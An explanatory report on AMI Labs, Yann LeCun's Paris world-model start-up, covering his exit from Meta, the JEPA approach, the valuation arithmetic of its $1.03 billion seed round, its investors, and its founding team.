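# AMI Labs and its $1.03 billion round to build world models

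## LeCun's departure from Meta and the founding of AMI Labs

Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, is an artificial intelligence company in Paris. The computer scientist Yann LeCun co-founded it in December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, the owner of Facebook, after twelve years. On 10 March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it had about a dozen employees at the time. LeCun thinks world models are a better way to reach human-level intelligence than the technology behind ChatGPT.

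### Language models and world models

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values set by training on examples. To write a sentence, an LLM scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, adds one to the text and repeats the process.

LLMs are generative models, which produce the data itself, such as words, pixels or frames of video. Any such network first converts its input into a representation (also called an embedding), a list of numbers that keeps some of the input's information and drops the rest. Two photographs of the same cup, taken from slightly different angles, may differ in nearly every pixel but have almost the same representation.

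A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the term similarly and links the modern idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions work.

When someone drops an open bottle of water, people can predict that it will fall and probably splash, but not where each drop will land. LeCun used a dropped bottle to make this point at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. An LLM can write a sentence about the fall, while a generative video model has to draw it frame by frame, including the droplets. The kind of world model LeCun wants would turn the scene into a representation that leaves out the droplets but keeps, say, the bottle's position and speed. Given the action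 "let go", it would predict the representation of the scene a moment later.

Some systems that companies sell as world models are generative and draw every frame, so the term "world model" alone does not distinguish LeCun's approach. On its website, AMI Labs describes its models more narrowly, as ones that ignore unpredictable details and "make predictions in representation space".

### LeCun's career

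LeCun was born near Paris in 1960. He earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987, then spent a year in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto before joining Bell Laboratories in New Jersey. There he developed the convolutional neural network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so it can recognise a shape it learned in one corner in any other. With Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner, he used these networks to build systems that read cheques automatically, as Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019) recounts.

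Many researchers doubted neural networks through the mid-1990s and early 2000s. LeCun says this changed in late 2012, when Hinton and two of his students trained a large convolutional network on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, and got much better accuracy than any existing method. People who take his current views seriously often have in mind that he stuck with an unpopular method for two decades and it succeeded. That record is a fair reason to hear him out, but it isn't evidence that his new method works.

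LeCun shared the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019). In his introduction to a *Daedalus* interview with LeCun, James Manyika calls the award the field's equivalent of a Nobel Prize (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

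Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013, a year after the ImageNet result, to found a research laboratory. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), now called Fundamental AI Research, often did work that was not directly tied to a product. LeCun later described the company he joined as a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche" in an interview with the *Financial Times*, according to Landymore in *Futurism*. He directed FAIR for five years. In 2018, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, he stepped down and stayed on as chief AI scientist. Journalists covering his exit often treat the two jobs as one and write that he led FAIR for all twelve years.

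### The 2022 proposal

AMI Labs' research programme took shape at Meta, which presented LeCun's ideas at a public event in February 2022. The presentation started by comparing how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager with no driving experience can learn in about 20 hours. The best autonomous systems, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), needed millions or billions of pieces of labelled data and millions of simulated practice trials, and still drove less reliably than a person.

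LeCun's explanation was that the teenager has already learned a model of the world. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, June 2022) set out a design for machines that would also learn one. He called it a position paper and "not a technical nor scholarly paper in the traditional sense". The design puts a predictive world model at the centre of an agent that has built-in drives and plans its actions over both short and long horizons. The world model learns by self-supervision, predicting hidden or future parts of its data without human labels.

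The proposal's main component is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network trained to predict a representation of missing or future data rather than the data itself. The full design stacks these networks in layers, with higher layers predicting further ahead in less detail. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) treats this hierarchical version as the core of the proposal. The design was still only a proposal, and the paper opens by listing what the field lacked, from domestic robots to cars that drive themselves anywhere.

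### Meta turns to language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after LeCun's paper. Meta's main answer was Llama, its own family of LLMs. LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Llama after the first version. In 2025, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast of reaching human-level AI by scaling up LLMs, "This is just not going to happen." Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the passage.

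Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and the release went badly. LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the published test results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview). LeCun had largely stayed out of the project, and his account of Zuckerberg's reaction is his own view.

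In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who was in his twenties, to lead a new superintelligence division. LeCun had reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, but after the reorganisation he reported to Wang (SiliconANGLE, 2025). LeCun's own research continued, and V-JEPA 2, a version of his architecture that learns from video, also came out in June, but Meta's money and attention were elsewhere. In *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) argued that Zuckerberg had given up looking for the next big shift in AI in order to copy the current one.

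Former FAIR employees described the laboratory as "dying a slow death", according to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025). In October Meta cut roughly 600 AI jobs, including those of senior FAIR directors. Storyboard18 reported that the cuts fell disproportionately on FAIR, and many observers took them as a sign that the group LeCun had built would matter less.

### Why he left

LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. The *Financial Times* broke the story on 11 November, and LeCun confirmed it on 19 November in a memo to staff and a Facebook post (*Fortune* dates the confirmation a day earlier). In the memo, he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). In the post, quoted by Channels TV (2025), he presented his new company as a continuation of the Advanced Machine Intelligence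 programme he had been pursuing with colleagues for several years. The company's name also dates from his time at Meta, which he had tried to get to adopt the term.

LeCun has explained his decision to leave in two different tones. At the RAISE Summit he was diplomatic. He said Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief had backed his research, but through 2025 the company focused on catching up on LLMs, believing that scale alone would produce human-level AI. He also said world models were a poor fit for Meta's business of connecting people, because their first uses will be in industry, controlling factories and engines.

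LeCun was much blunter in an interview with the *Financial Times* around the time he left. He said Wang learned fast but had "no experience with research or how you practice research". He said of the new reporting line that nobody tells a researcher what to do, least of all "a researcher like me". He complained that product teams had chosen safe, proven ideas over FAIR's new ones, and that Meta's recent AI hires were "completely LLM-pilled". Staying had become "politically difficult", he said, and he suspected that some people at the company wanted him to stop saying publicly that LLMs were a dead end.

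Reporters' accounts are closer to the blunt version. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025) repeated Bloomberg's report that LeCun had "clashed with others internally". Landymore attributed the exit mostly to his increasingly fraught relationship with Zuckerberg and Wang. Meta did not immediately respond to the San Mateo Daily Journal's request for comment, and much of the public story comes from LeCun himself.

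The two accounts are compatible. LeCun published his alternative to LLMs three years before Wang arrived, so he did not invent his doubts about them after a quarrel. But he held the same opinions throughout those three years and stayed. His standing at Meta changed in 2025, when he had a new boss and a weakened laboratory, so office politics probably explain the timing of his departure better than the science does. He also had some reason to be gentle when he gave the gentler account, because Meta and the new company planned to work together.

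### From registration to launch

AMI Labs was formally founded on 15 December 2025. Three days later LeCun announced on LinkedIn that Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, would be chief executive. LeCun became executive chairman.

*AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) reported on 19 December that AMI Labs was already seeking €500 million. According to the same article, LeCun had explained at a conference earlier that month why he was basing the company in France. He said Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized by the current models of generative AI", and that a researcher who wanted to try something else had to leave it.

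Smith also reported that Meta would not invest. The two companies planned a partnership instead. LeCun had written in his post that some of the new research would overlap with Meta's commercial interests and some would not.

The company launched its website in January 2026 and confirmed there that it was building world models, as observers had guessed. TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup* said that several key details had been "hiding in plain sight". The company states its creed on the site: "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world."

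Published accounts give different start dates for AMI Labs, mostly because they refer to different events. Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, puts the launch in January, when the company made its plans public. The company titled its 10 March funding announcement "Official launch". That day, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) described the firm as "not yet three months old", which fits the December founding date.

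AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) is mostly a list of the funds, companies and individuals that invested in the $1.03 billion round, and Meta is not among them. The round valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new investment.

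## The size and price of the round

AMI Labs sold shares in a priced round, in which a company and its investors agree on a pre-money valuation, the company's value before the new money arrives. Dividing that valuation by the number of existing shares gives the price at which the company issues new shares to the investors. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

Cathay Capital, one of the lead investors, says in its press release *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million) at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion (about €3 billion). The post-money valuation was therefore about $4.53 billion.

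Suppose, to make the sum concrete, that AMI Labs had 35 million shares before the round. Each would have cost $100, and $1.03 billion would have bought 10.3 million new ones. The new investors would then own 10.3 million of 45.3 million shares, or 22.7%. The number of shares I started from makes no difference, because the general rule is:

investors' share = money raised ÷ (pre-money valuation + money raised) = 1.03 ÷ 4.53 = 22.7%

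SBVA (2026), a venture capital firm in Seoul, announced that it had committed €30 million. By the same method, that is about 3.4% of the round and just under 0.8% of the company.

The 22.7% figure is correct only if all the money bought new shares. Investors sometimes buy part of their stake from the founders, and that money doesn't go to the company. If $100 million of this round had gone to existing shareholders, the post-money valuation would have been $4.43 billion and the investors would own 23.3%. A sale of that size would be unusual for a company less than three months old.

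The founders and early staff may keep less than the other 77.3%, because seed investors often ask a company to set aside shares for future employees and count them in the pre-money valuation. A reserve equal to 10% of the company after the round would cut the existing holders' share to 67.3% without changing the investors' share.

### Which valuation the reports mean

Several outlets reported the $3.5 billion valuation without saying it was pre-money. Tech.eu's *Yann LeCun's Paris-based AI world model startup raises more than $1BN* (2026) gave "a $3.5bn valuation", and SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) described the company as "now valued at $3.5 billion". The second wording is wrong if taken literally, since the company was worth $4.53 billion after the round. Bloomberg specified that the $3.5 billion excluded the money raised,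 and Cyprus Mail (2026) called it a pre-money figure.

The $3.5 billion valuation is pre-money, so it excludes the $1.03 billion raised. Treating it as post-money would wrongly imply that the investors bought 29.4% of the company and that it was worth only $2.47 billion before the round. It would also distort comparisons with other start-ups, which often announce the larger, post-money figure.

### From €500 million to €890 million

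In December 2025, AMI Labs was seeking €500 million (then about $586 million), at a valuation Smith put at roughly $3.5 billion. Less than three months later, it had raised 78% more in euros than it had sought (76% more in dollars, because the exchange rate had moved slightly), at the same headline valuation.

Smith did not specify whether the December valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it was pre-money, the original plan would have sold 14.3% of the company, and that valuation did not change between December and March. If it was post-money, the plan would have sold 16.7%, and the pre-money valuation rose by about a fifth, from $2.91 billion to $3.5 billion. Either way, the company got most of the extra money by selling a larger stake. To raise $1.03 billion by selling only 14.3%, it would have needed a pre-money valuation of about $6.15 billion.

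A company that gets more demand for its shares than expected can raise the price, sell more shares, or do both. AMI Labs mostly sold more shares. That suits a company planning long-term research, because the extra cash lets it work for longer before the next round, while a higher valuation alone adds no cash. But selling more shares leaves the founders owning less of the company.

The final amount was large for a seed round, which is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The name suggests a small sum to get a business started. LeCun told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that this one was "actually supposed to be a seed round" but had grown so big that the people involved called it a "coconut" round, after a much larger seed (Knees and Holtermann, 2026, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*).

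The name did not catch on. SBVA called the deal a seed round in its own announcement, and so did LeCun when he boasted about its size.

### The European record

LeCun described the deal on 10 March as "one of the largest seeds ever, probably the largest for a European company". Tech.eu called it Europe's largest-ever seed round, as did Crunchbase News, which relied on Crunchbase's own funding data.

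They were right at the time, by a wide margin. Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds language models, raised €105 million in its seed round in June 2023, which reporters then called a European record. AMI Labs raised about eight and a half times as much. Its round equalled 37% of all the seed funding European technology companies raised in 2025, which was just over €2.4 billion according to Tech.eu (2026). In August 2026, a $100 million round for a company called Callosum was still among Europe's largest ever seeds, according to the law firm that advised on it (Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Atomico on Callosum's US$100 Million Series Seed* (2026)).

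Thinking Machines Lab, the San Francisco company founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its first round in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. That was nearly twice as much as AMI Labs raised in its own first round.

LeCun had good reason to say "probably", because another startup was already seeking a similar sum. On 18 February, Sifted's *Ex-DeepMind scientist seeks $1bn for 'superhuman intelligence' startup* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that David Silver, who had worked on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, was raising $1 billion for a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Sifted noted that the deal could become Europe's biggest seed round.

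On 27 April, 48 days after AMI Labs' announcement, Ineffable announced a $1.1 billion seed round, which Muvija M (2026) of Reuters called Europe's largest to date. It was about $70 million, or 7%, larger than AMI Labs' round.

Ineffable's seed round valued it about 13% higher than AMI Labs, counting the new money in both cases. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), published by the company's lawyers, Cooley, gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion, and the matching figure for AMI Labs is $4.53 billion. Comparing the $5.1 billion with AMI Labs' pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion would wrongly put the gap at 46%. Ineffable's own pre-money valuation was $4 billion. The two companies sold similar stakes, 21.6% for Ineffable and 22.7% for AMI Labs.

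Ineffable still appears to hold the European record in early December 2026. On 7 September, *Fortune* (2026) called its round the largest European seed ever. Ten days later, Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that Emulate, another British startup, was negotiating a seed round of up to $700 million. Three former members of DeepMind's world-model team had founded Emulate in August. The terms of the round were not final, but even the full amount would rank third among European seed rounds.

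The reports on Emulate may contain the same confusion over valuations. According to Dina, the *Financial Times* put Emulate's pre-money valuation at $3.7 billion and Bloomberg put it at $3 billion. The difference is the $700 million the company hoped to raise, so one of the two figures may be post-money.

AMI Labs therefore held the record for seven weeks. Because Ineffable is British, AMI Labs still seems to have the largest seed round of any company in the European Union. Neither record means very much, since companies decide what to call a "seed" round, and a billion-dollar round with another name would not appear in the rankings.

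### How long the money could last

AMI Labs expects its two main costs to be computing power and talent. LeCun told Knees and Holtermann that the company planned to spend the weeks after the announcement hiring. AMI Labs has not published a budget, so the three budgets below are assumptions, meant only to show the range.

These estimates assume that an employee costs $1 million a year in cash, including taxes, office space and equipment. This may be high for Paris, but leading AI researchers are expensive. They also assume that renting one AI chip costs $2.50 an hour, or about $22,000 for a full year (8,760 hours × $2.50).

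| Assumed size | Staff, per year | Computing, per year | Total, per year | $1.03 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, 2,000 chips | $50 million | $44 million | $94 million | 11 years |
| 150 people, 5,000 chips | $150 million | $110 million | $260 million | 4 years |
| 300 people, 15,000 chips | $300 million | $330 million | $630 million | 1.6 years |

AMI Labs started with about a dozen employees, so it could not sensibly spend $630 million in its first year. It is also unlikely to keep spending only $94 million a year for eleven years. If it spent $94 million in the first year, $260 million in the second and $630 million a year from then on, the first two years would cost $354 million. The remaining $676 million would last about another 13 months, until spring 2029.

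If AMI Labs had raised the $586 million it reportedly sought in December, the money would run out in the summer of 2028 on the same path. The additional $444 million would cover a little over eight months at the largest budget, or about 20 months at the middle one.

Computing costs are harder to predict than staff costs because a company can rent another 10,000 chips with one contract, while recruiting 220 good researchers could take years. Under these assumptions, the chips and the researchers would cost the same. If the average employee cost $2 million rather than $1 million, the middle budget would rise to $410 million and the money would last two and a half years instead of four. AMI Labs can save cash by paying people partly in shares, but this reduces everyone else's stake.

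These estimates leave out revenue and interest. At an assumed interest rate of 3%, $1.03 billion would earn about $31 million in the first year, a third of the smallest budget but only 5% of the largest. The estimates also run until the money is gone, but companies start looking for more well before then, often a year ahead. In the rising-budget scenario, AMI Labs would have to start raising money again in the first half of 2028.

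## Who invested and what they may gain

On 10 March, AMI Labs named 27 investors in this round, including Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and the Mulliez family, which is behind the sports retailer Decathlon. All of them profit if the company's shares rise. Some also build robots, run warehouses or sell chips, so they could become its customers, suppliers or competitors. AMI Labs will probably turn to its existing investors first when it next needs money.

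### The investor list

AMI Labs listed its investors in three groups: five co-lead investors, ten "long-term global investors and strategic backers", and a group credited with "additional significant participation". It did not explain what separates the second group, which includes Nvidia, from the third, which includes Samsung.

French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer* lists 71 investors, 44 of whom AMI Labs did not name. The journal's later update, *Surfaced 7 additional AMI seed round investors*, gives a total of 89, although its categories (12 companies, 27 venture capital firms and 48 individuals) add up to 87. The journal counts several fund partners as well as their funds, so the number of separate decisions to invest was smaller.

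The first six rows of this table list the 27 investors that AMI Labs named. The last row adds venture firms that French Tech Journal found. The right-hand column is inference.

| Kind | Investors | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Lead investors | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital, Bezos Expeditions | Profit on the shares |
| Industrial and technology companies | Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, Sea | Early use of the models; for Nvidia, also chip sales |
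| State-linked investors | Temasek, Bpifrance Digital Venture | Profit and national technology policy |
| French business groups and family holdings | Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault, Association Familiale Mulliez, Artémis, Aglaé Lab, Publicis Groupe, ZEBOX Ventures | Profit; for some, early use of the models |
| Other investment firms | SBVA, New Legacy Ventures, Alpha Intelligence Capital | Profit; for SBVA, also technology for Asian industry |
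| Individuals | Eric Schmidt, Mark Cuban, Xavier Niel, Jim Breyer, Mark Leslie, Tim Berners-Lee, Rosemary Berners-Lee | Profit |
| Venture firms AMI Labs did not name | Eurazeo, daphni, 20VC, Headline, Serena, Founders Future, Drysdale Ventures, firstminute capital, Global Founders Capital, Resonance, Shorooq, Inception Fund, C4 Ventures, The Virtual Reality Fund, Eval Ventures, Obvious Ventures, 2077 Ventures | Profit |

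Cathay and Hiro named the same investors as AMI Labs, except that both left out Rosemary Berners-Lee, who invested jointly with her husband Tim. Some unannounced firms have themselves confirmed that they invested. The French firm Serena, for example, lists AMI Labs in its online portfolio (Serena's *AMI Labs*).

### The lead investors

Four of the five lead investors are venture capital firms. They collect money from institutions and wealthy people, buy shares in young companies and hope to sell those shares years later at a large profit. Many of the companies fail, so a firm's returns depend on a few big successes.

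Hiro Capital, a firm in London and Luxembourg, invested around €50 million for about 1.3% of AMI Labs, according to Tech.eu's *Hiro Capital boss on LeCun, Clegg, and AI investing* (2026). The money came from a fund of more than €500 million that Hiro was still raising, so nearly a tenth of the planned fund may have gone into one start-up. For this stake alone to return €500 million, AMI Labs would have to be worth about $45 billion, ten times its value after the round, and more once later investors had diluted Hiro's share.

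Hiro's managing partner, Luke Alvarez, told Tech.eu that the firm's relationship with LeCun gave it "an early heads up" that he was leaving Meta. LeCun joined Hiro's advisory board in December 2025. His old friend Nick Clegg, once Meta's president of global affairs and now a partner at Hiro, had introduced him to the firm. Laurent Solly, AMI Labs' chief operating officer, is also on the advisory board, according to Hiro Capital (2026). According to French Tech Journal, LeCun and AMI Labs co-founder Pascale Fung advise another investor, Alpha Intelligence Capital. Neither firm was judging LeCun's project as an outsider, though these ties don't make the investments improper.

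Cathay Innovation's investment grew out of its relationship with LeBrun. Denis Barrier, its co-founder and chief executive, said in the firm's press release that it had backed LeBrun at Nabla "from the early days". He said their first discussion of AMI Labs "wasn't a pitch" but a conversation between partners who already trusted each other.

Greycroft and HV Capital also published their reasons for investing. In *Investing in AMI*, Settle and Deveney (2026) wrote that the team convinced Greycroft, and praised LeBrun's "commercial discipline". They expect uses in industrial systems, robotics and manufacturing. Alexander Joël-Carbonell, a partner at HV Capital in Munich, hopes world models will be Europe's answer to American LLMs. In the firm's *World Models: The Future of AI*, he said they "feel like a predominantly European phenomenon". That is an exaggeration, since Nvidia and other American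 companies also build them.

The fifth lead investor, Bezos Expeditions, manages the private investments of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. It gave no reasons in the Cathay or Hiro press releases. The money is Bezos's rather than Amazon's, though Amazon's warehouses would be an obvious place to use robots that plan their own movements. Bezos is also assembling his own AI team for a venture called Project Prometheus, according to French Tech Journal.

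The London fund firstminute capital, one of the smaller investors, normally backs founders who are raising $2 million to $3 million. It had also invested in Nabla. In *Why we backed Yann Lecun's $1B seed round*, firstminute investor Michael Stothard gave the team as his first reason and wrote that "venture is a people game". He also cited an Nvidia estimate that AI for the physical world is a $100 trillion market. That estimate deserves little weight, because it is close to the world's annual economic output and comes from a company that sells the chips.

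These firms had good reasons to trust LeCun and LeBrun, but none cited an experiment in which LeCun's method beat a rival one. Their investment is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

### Companies that could become customers

A carmaker might want robots that can handle parts lying in unexpected positions. As a shareholder in AMI Labs, it could learn early what the models can do and offer a factory for a trial. AMI Labs would get data from real machines in return. *AMI Labs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, points out that industrial AI depends on this kind of data, which AMI Labs doesn't control.

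AMI Labs' investors include Toyota Ventures, Samsung and Sea. Toyota Ventures, the carmaker's venture capital arm, also backs Pickle Robot and Intuition Robotics (Toyota Ventures' *We are Explorers Seeking Disruptors and Innovators*). Samsung makes many kinds of electronics, and Sea owns the online marketplace Shopee. AMI Labs has since made plans to work with Toyota and Samsung.

SBVA was the most explicit about its aims besides profit. It intends to arrange trials of the technology with large Asian companies and to help Korean start-ups adopt it early. Part of SBVA's €30 million came from a new fund whose own investors include the online retailer Coupang and the industrial group Doosan. Both therefore have a small indirect interest in AMI Labs, although neither is on the company's list of investors. An unnamed AMI Labs official welcomed the chance to build "deep partnerships in Korea and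 across Asia".

Sacra argues that the industrial investors' stakes are "not passive financial relationships" and that these companies could help design AMI Labs' products. That may be right, but Sacra inferred it largely from who the investors are. Owning shares doesn't oblige a company to buy the product, and corporate venture arms often invest just to monitor a technology.

The link between investing and working together is clearer in Abu Dhabi. Two companies there, Presight and Shorooq, set up a $100 million fund that joined the round, according to Middle East AI News' *Yann LeCun’s AMI joins Presight–Shorooq $100m AI fund*. The fund offers its start-ups access to Presight's computing infrastructure and to the wider network of G42, a large technology group. In October 2026, about seven months after the round, G42 and one of its portfolio companies, Analog, signed memoranda of understanding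 with AMI Labs (TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026)). Such memoranda usually record an intention to work together and don't commit anyone to spend money.

### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI companies train their models. When it invests in those companies, some of its money can come back as chip sales.

Suppose Nvidia pays a start-up $100 million for shares, and the start-up spends $80 million of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia records $80 million in real sales that look like demand from an independent customer, although Nvidia supplied the cash. If the start-up fails, Nvidia loses both a customer and its investment, and anyone who took the sales as a sign of healthy demand will have been misled. The start-up may also be reluctant to buy a competitor's chips, even if they are cheaper.

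Very little is public about Nvidia's stake in AMI Labs. AMI Labs and Bloomberg both named Nvidia as a backer. In its announcement, AMI Labs did not say how much Nvidia invested, whether Nvidia paid in cash or computing time, or whether AMI Labs had promised to buy Nvidia's chips. AMI Labs may well use those chips anyway, as most AI laboratories do.

Nvidia's investment can't have been large by its standards. Its sales exceed $200 billion a year, and the entire round was about half of one per cent of that. Any circular effect on its accounts would therefore be tiny, and would matter only when added to its many other investments in AI companies.

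Nvidia's conflict of interest is a bigger issue for AMI Labs. As Sacra points out, Nvidia offers its own family of world models, Cosmos, to the same robotics and automation customers. The robot makers Agility Robotics and Figure were among the early Cosmos users. Nvidia earns money from chips whichever world model succeeds, so it does best if many well-funded companies compete, and it has much less reason to want AMI Labs to beat the others.

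### Money from Singapore and France

Temasek is an investment company owned by the Singaporean state. Its portfolio was worth S$518 billion ($401 billion) in July 2026, according to Asia Tech Review's *Singapore’s sovereign wealth funds are doubling down on AI startup investments*. Even if Temasek had paid for the whole round, it would have spent only about 0.25% of its portfolio.

Singapore's state-owned investors Temasek and GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, made 13 AI investments in the first half of 2026, up from seven in all of 2025. Between them, they own shares in the leading LLM companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in AMI Labs, whose founder, Yann LeCun, calls LLMs a dead end. For investors of this size, a small stake in AMI Labs is a cheap hedge in case he is right.

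Singapore may also want the research jobs. LeCun told *The Straits Times* that "Singapore is a very important location for us" and praised its "talent pool", in an interview republished in The Star's *AI ‘godfather’ raises US$1bil for start-up* (2026). AMI Labs has an office there. The government has announced a National AI Council under the prime minister, and the Singapore Economic Development Board, which tries to attract foreign companies, posted the story on its website. Temasek's reasons for investing can only be inferred, however, because LeCun was explaining why he wanted Singapore's money.

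Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has a clearer policy motive. A year before the round, Bpifrance (2025) announced a €10 billion plan to develop the country's AI sector and help French companies adopt the technology. It had already backed Mistral AI and Poolside in 2023 and another AI company, H, in 2024. Like Temasek, it has also invested in LLM companies, so its investment in AMI Labs doesn't mean it shares LeCun's view of LLMs.

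Other states may have a small indirect interest through Shorooq. French Tech Journal lists sovereign funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia among the firm's backers.

### French business families and individuals

Some of the French groups have a lot of physical work to automate. The Mulliez family's holdings include the supermarket chain Auchan as well as Decathlon. ZEBOX Ventures belongs to the shipping company CMA CGM, and the Dassault group builds aircraft. Automating physical work is less relevant to the advertising company Publicis, and to Artémis and Aglaé, which have links to the luxury groups Kering and LVMH. These investors may have wanted an early stake in a prominent French AI company.

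The individuals probably invested mainly for profit. Schmidt used to run Google, Niel founded the French telecoms company Iliad, and Breyer invested early in Facebook. Their names are also useful to AMI Labs and to the other investors. SBVA, for instance, mentioned Bezos and Schmidt in its announcement.

### The undisclosed terms

Hiro's €50 million and SBVA's €30 million are the only investments whose size is public, and together they make up 9% of the round. If the other four lead investors had each put in €50 million too, the five would have supplied €250 million, or 28%. So either some lead investors put in far more than Hiro, or most of the money came from investors who didn't lead the round.

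Control of the company is just as unclear. Dana Settle of Greycroft has joined the board, according to French Tech Journal, but AMI Labs did not mention board seats or voting rights in its announcement. Ownership percentages alone don't determine who is in charge, because founders sometimes keep shares with extra votes and an investor with a small stake can have the right to block a sale.

How any proceeds are divided also depends on terms that AMI Labs has not published. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back before the founders receive anything if another company buys the business. Suppose AMI Labs' investors have this right and the company sells for $1.5 billion, about a third of its value after the round. They could take back their full $1.03 billion, leaving $470 million for everyone else. With ordinary shares, they would receive only $341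 million.

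## Who runs the company, and from where

AMI Labs' website lists seven founders: Yann LeCun, Alexandre LeBrun, Laurent Solly, Saining Xie, Pascale Fung, Michael Rabbat and Min Lin. All except Lin have worked at Meta, most of them in FAIR, the laboratory LeCun founded there. The company's research plan also resembles part of FAIR's.

### The chairman and the chief executive

LeCun is executive chairman, so he chairs the board and also works in the company. According to Becher, he and LeBrun divided the job deliberately. LeCun oversees the research and its long-term direction, and LeBrun handles daily management. They had a version of this arrangement at Meta, where LeBrun worked under LeCun.

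LeCun has several other commitments. He has been a professor at New York University (NYU) since 2003, according to Aleph's *Yann LeCun*. In 2026 he also joined the scientific advisory board of Cellular Intelligence, which applies AI to medicine, and a new venture capital firm, 224 Ventures, French Tech Journal reported. These commitments would worry investors if he were chief executive. They are more normal for a chairman, but they make the company depend heavily on LeBrun.

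LeBrun studied engineering in Paris. Aleph's *Alexandre Lebrun* describes the three companies he founded before joining AMI Labs. VirtuOz built chatbots for businesses, and the speech-recognition company Nuance bought it in 2012. Wit.ai helped programmers build software that could interpret ordinary sentences, and Facebook bought it in 2015. LeBrun then headed engineering at FAIR for four years before co-founding Nabla, which makes software for doctors. He told *Forbes* that the chance to use world models in healthcare was a big reason he took the job at AMI Labs, according to TechCrunch. Brian Manning replaced him as head of Nabla in the summer of 2026, so LeBrun seems to have held both jobs for some months.

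LeBrun has a good record, having sold two companies, but all three of his earlier businesses worked mainly with language. AMI Labs hopes to sell to manufacturers and robot makers, who buy differently and test for longer.

Solly, the chief operating officer, spent twelve years at Meta and ran its European business. Before that he headed the advertising arm of the French broadcaster TF1 and was chief of staff to the politician Nicolas Sarkozy. French Tech Journal credits him with building up FAIR's Paris laboratory. He has contacts in French business and government that the scientists lack.

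### The scientists

Xie, the chief science officer, is an assistant professor at NYU who previously worked at FAIR and Google DeepMind. He specialises in visual representation learning, or training networks to turn images into useful representations. This is central to the company's plan because a JEPA can only predict what its encoder has kept. His most influential work is on generative models. He and William Peebles designed the diffusion transformer, the type of network behind OpenAI's video generator Sora. He also worked on VSTAT, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether models can keep track of changing objects and events through a video. A robot would need that skill to remember where a cup is after someone's arm has hidden it.

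Rabbat, the vice president of world models, has the closest connection to the JEPA experiments of any founder apart from LeCun. He taught at McGill University for more than eleven years and directed FAIR's Montreal laboratory. He co-wrote the papers on I-JEPA (2023), which learns from still images, and V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learns from video and which the researchers adapted to plan a robot arm's movements. V-JEPA 2 is probably the closest thing to an early version of what AMI Labs wants to build.

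Fung is chief research and innovation officer. She was a senior director at FAIR and holds a chair at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. She co-wrote the paper on VL-JEPA, which answers questions about images and video by predicting a representation of the answer instead of composing it word by word. The paper's lead author, Delong Chen, a doctoral student at her university, joined AMI Labs' founding team in Paris. Fung has described wearable assistants that could guide someone through the Paris metro or a pastry recipe. These would have to follow what the wearer was doing and anticipate the next step.

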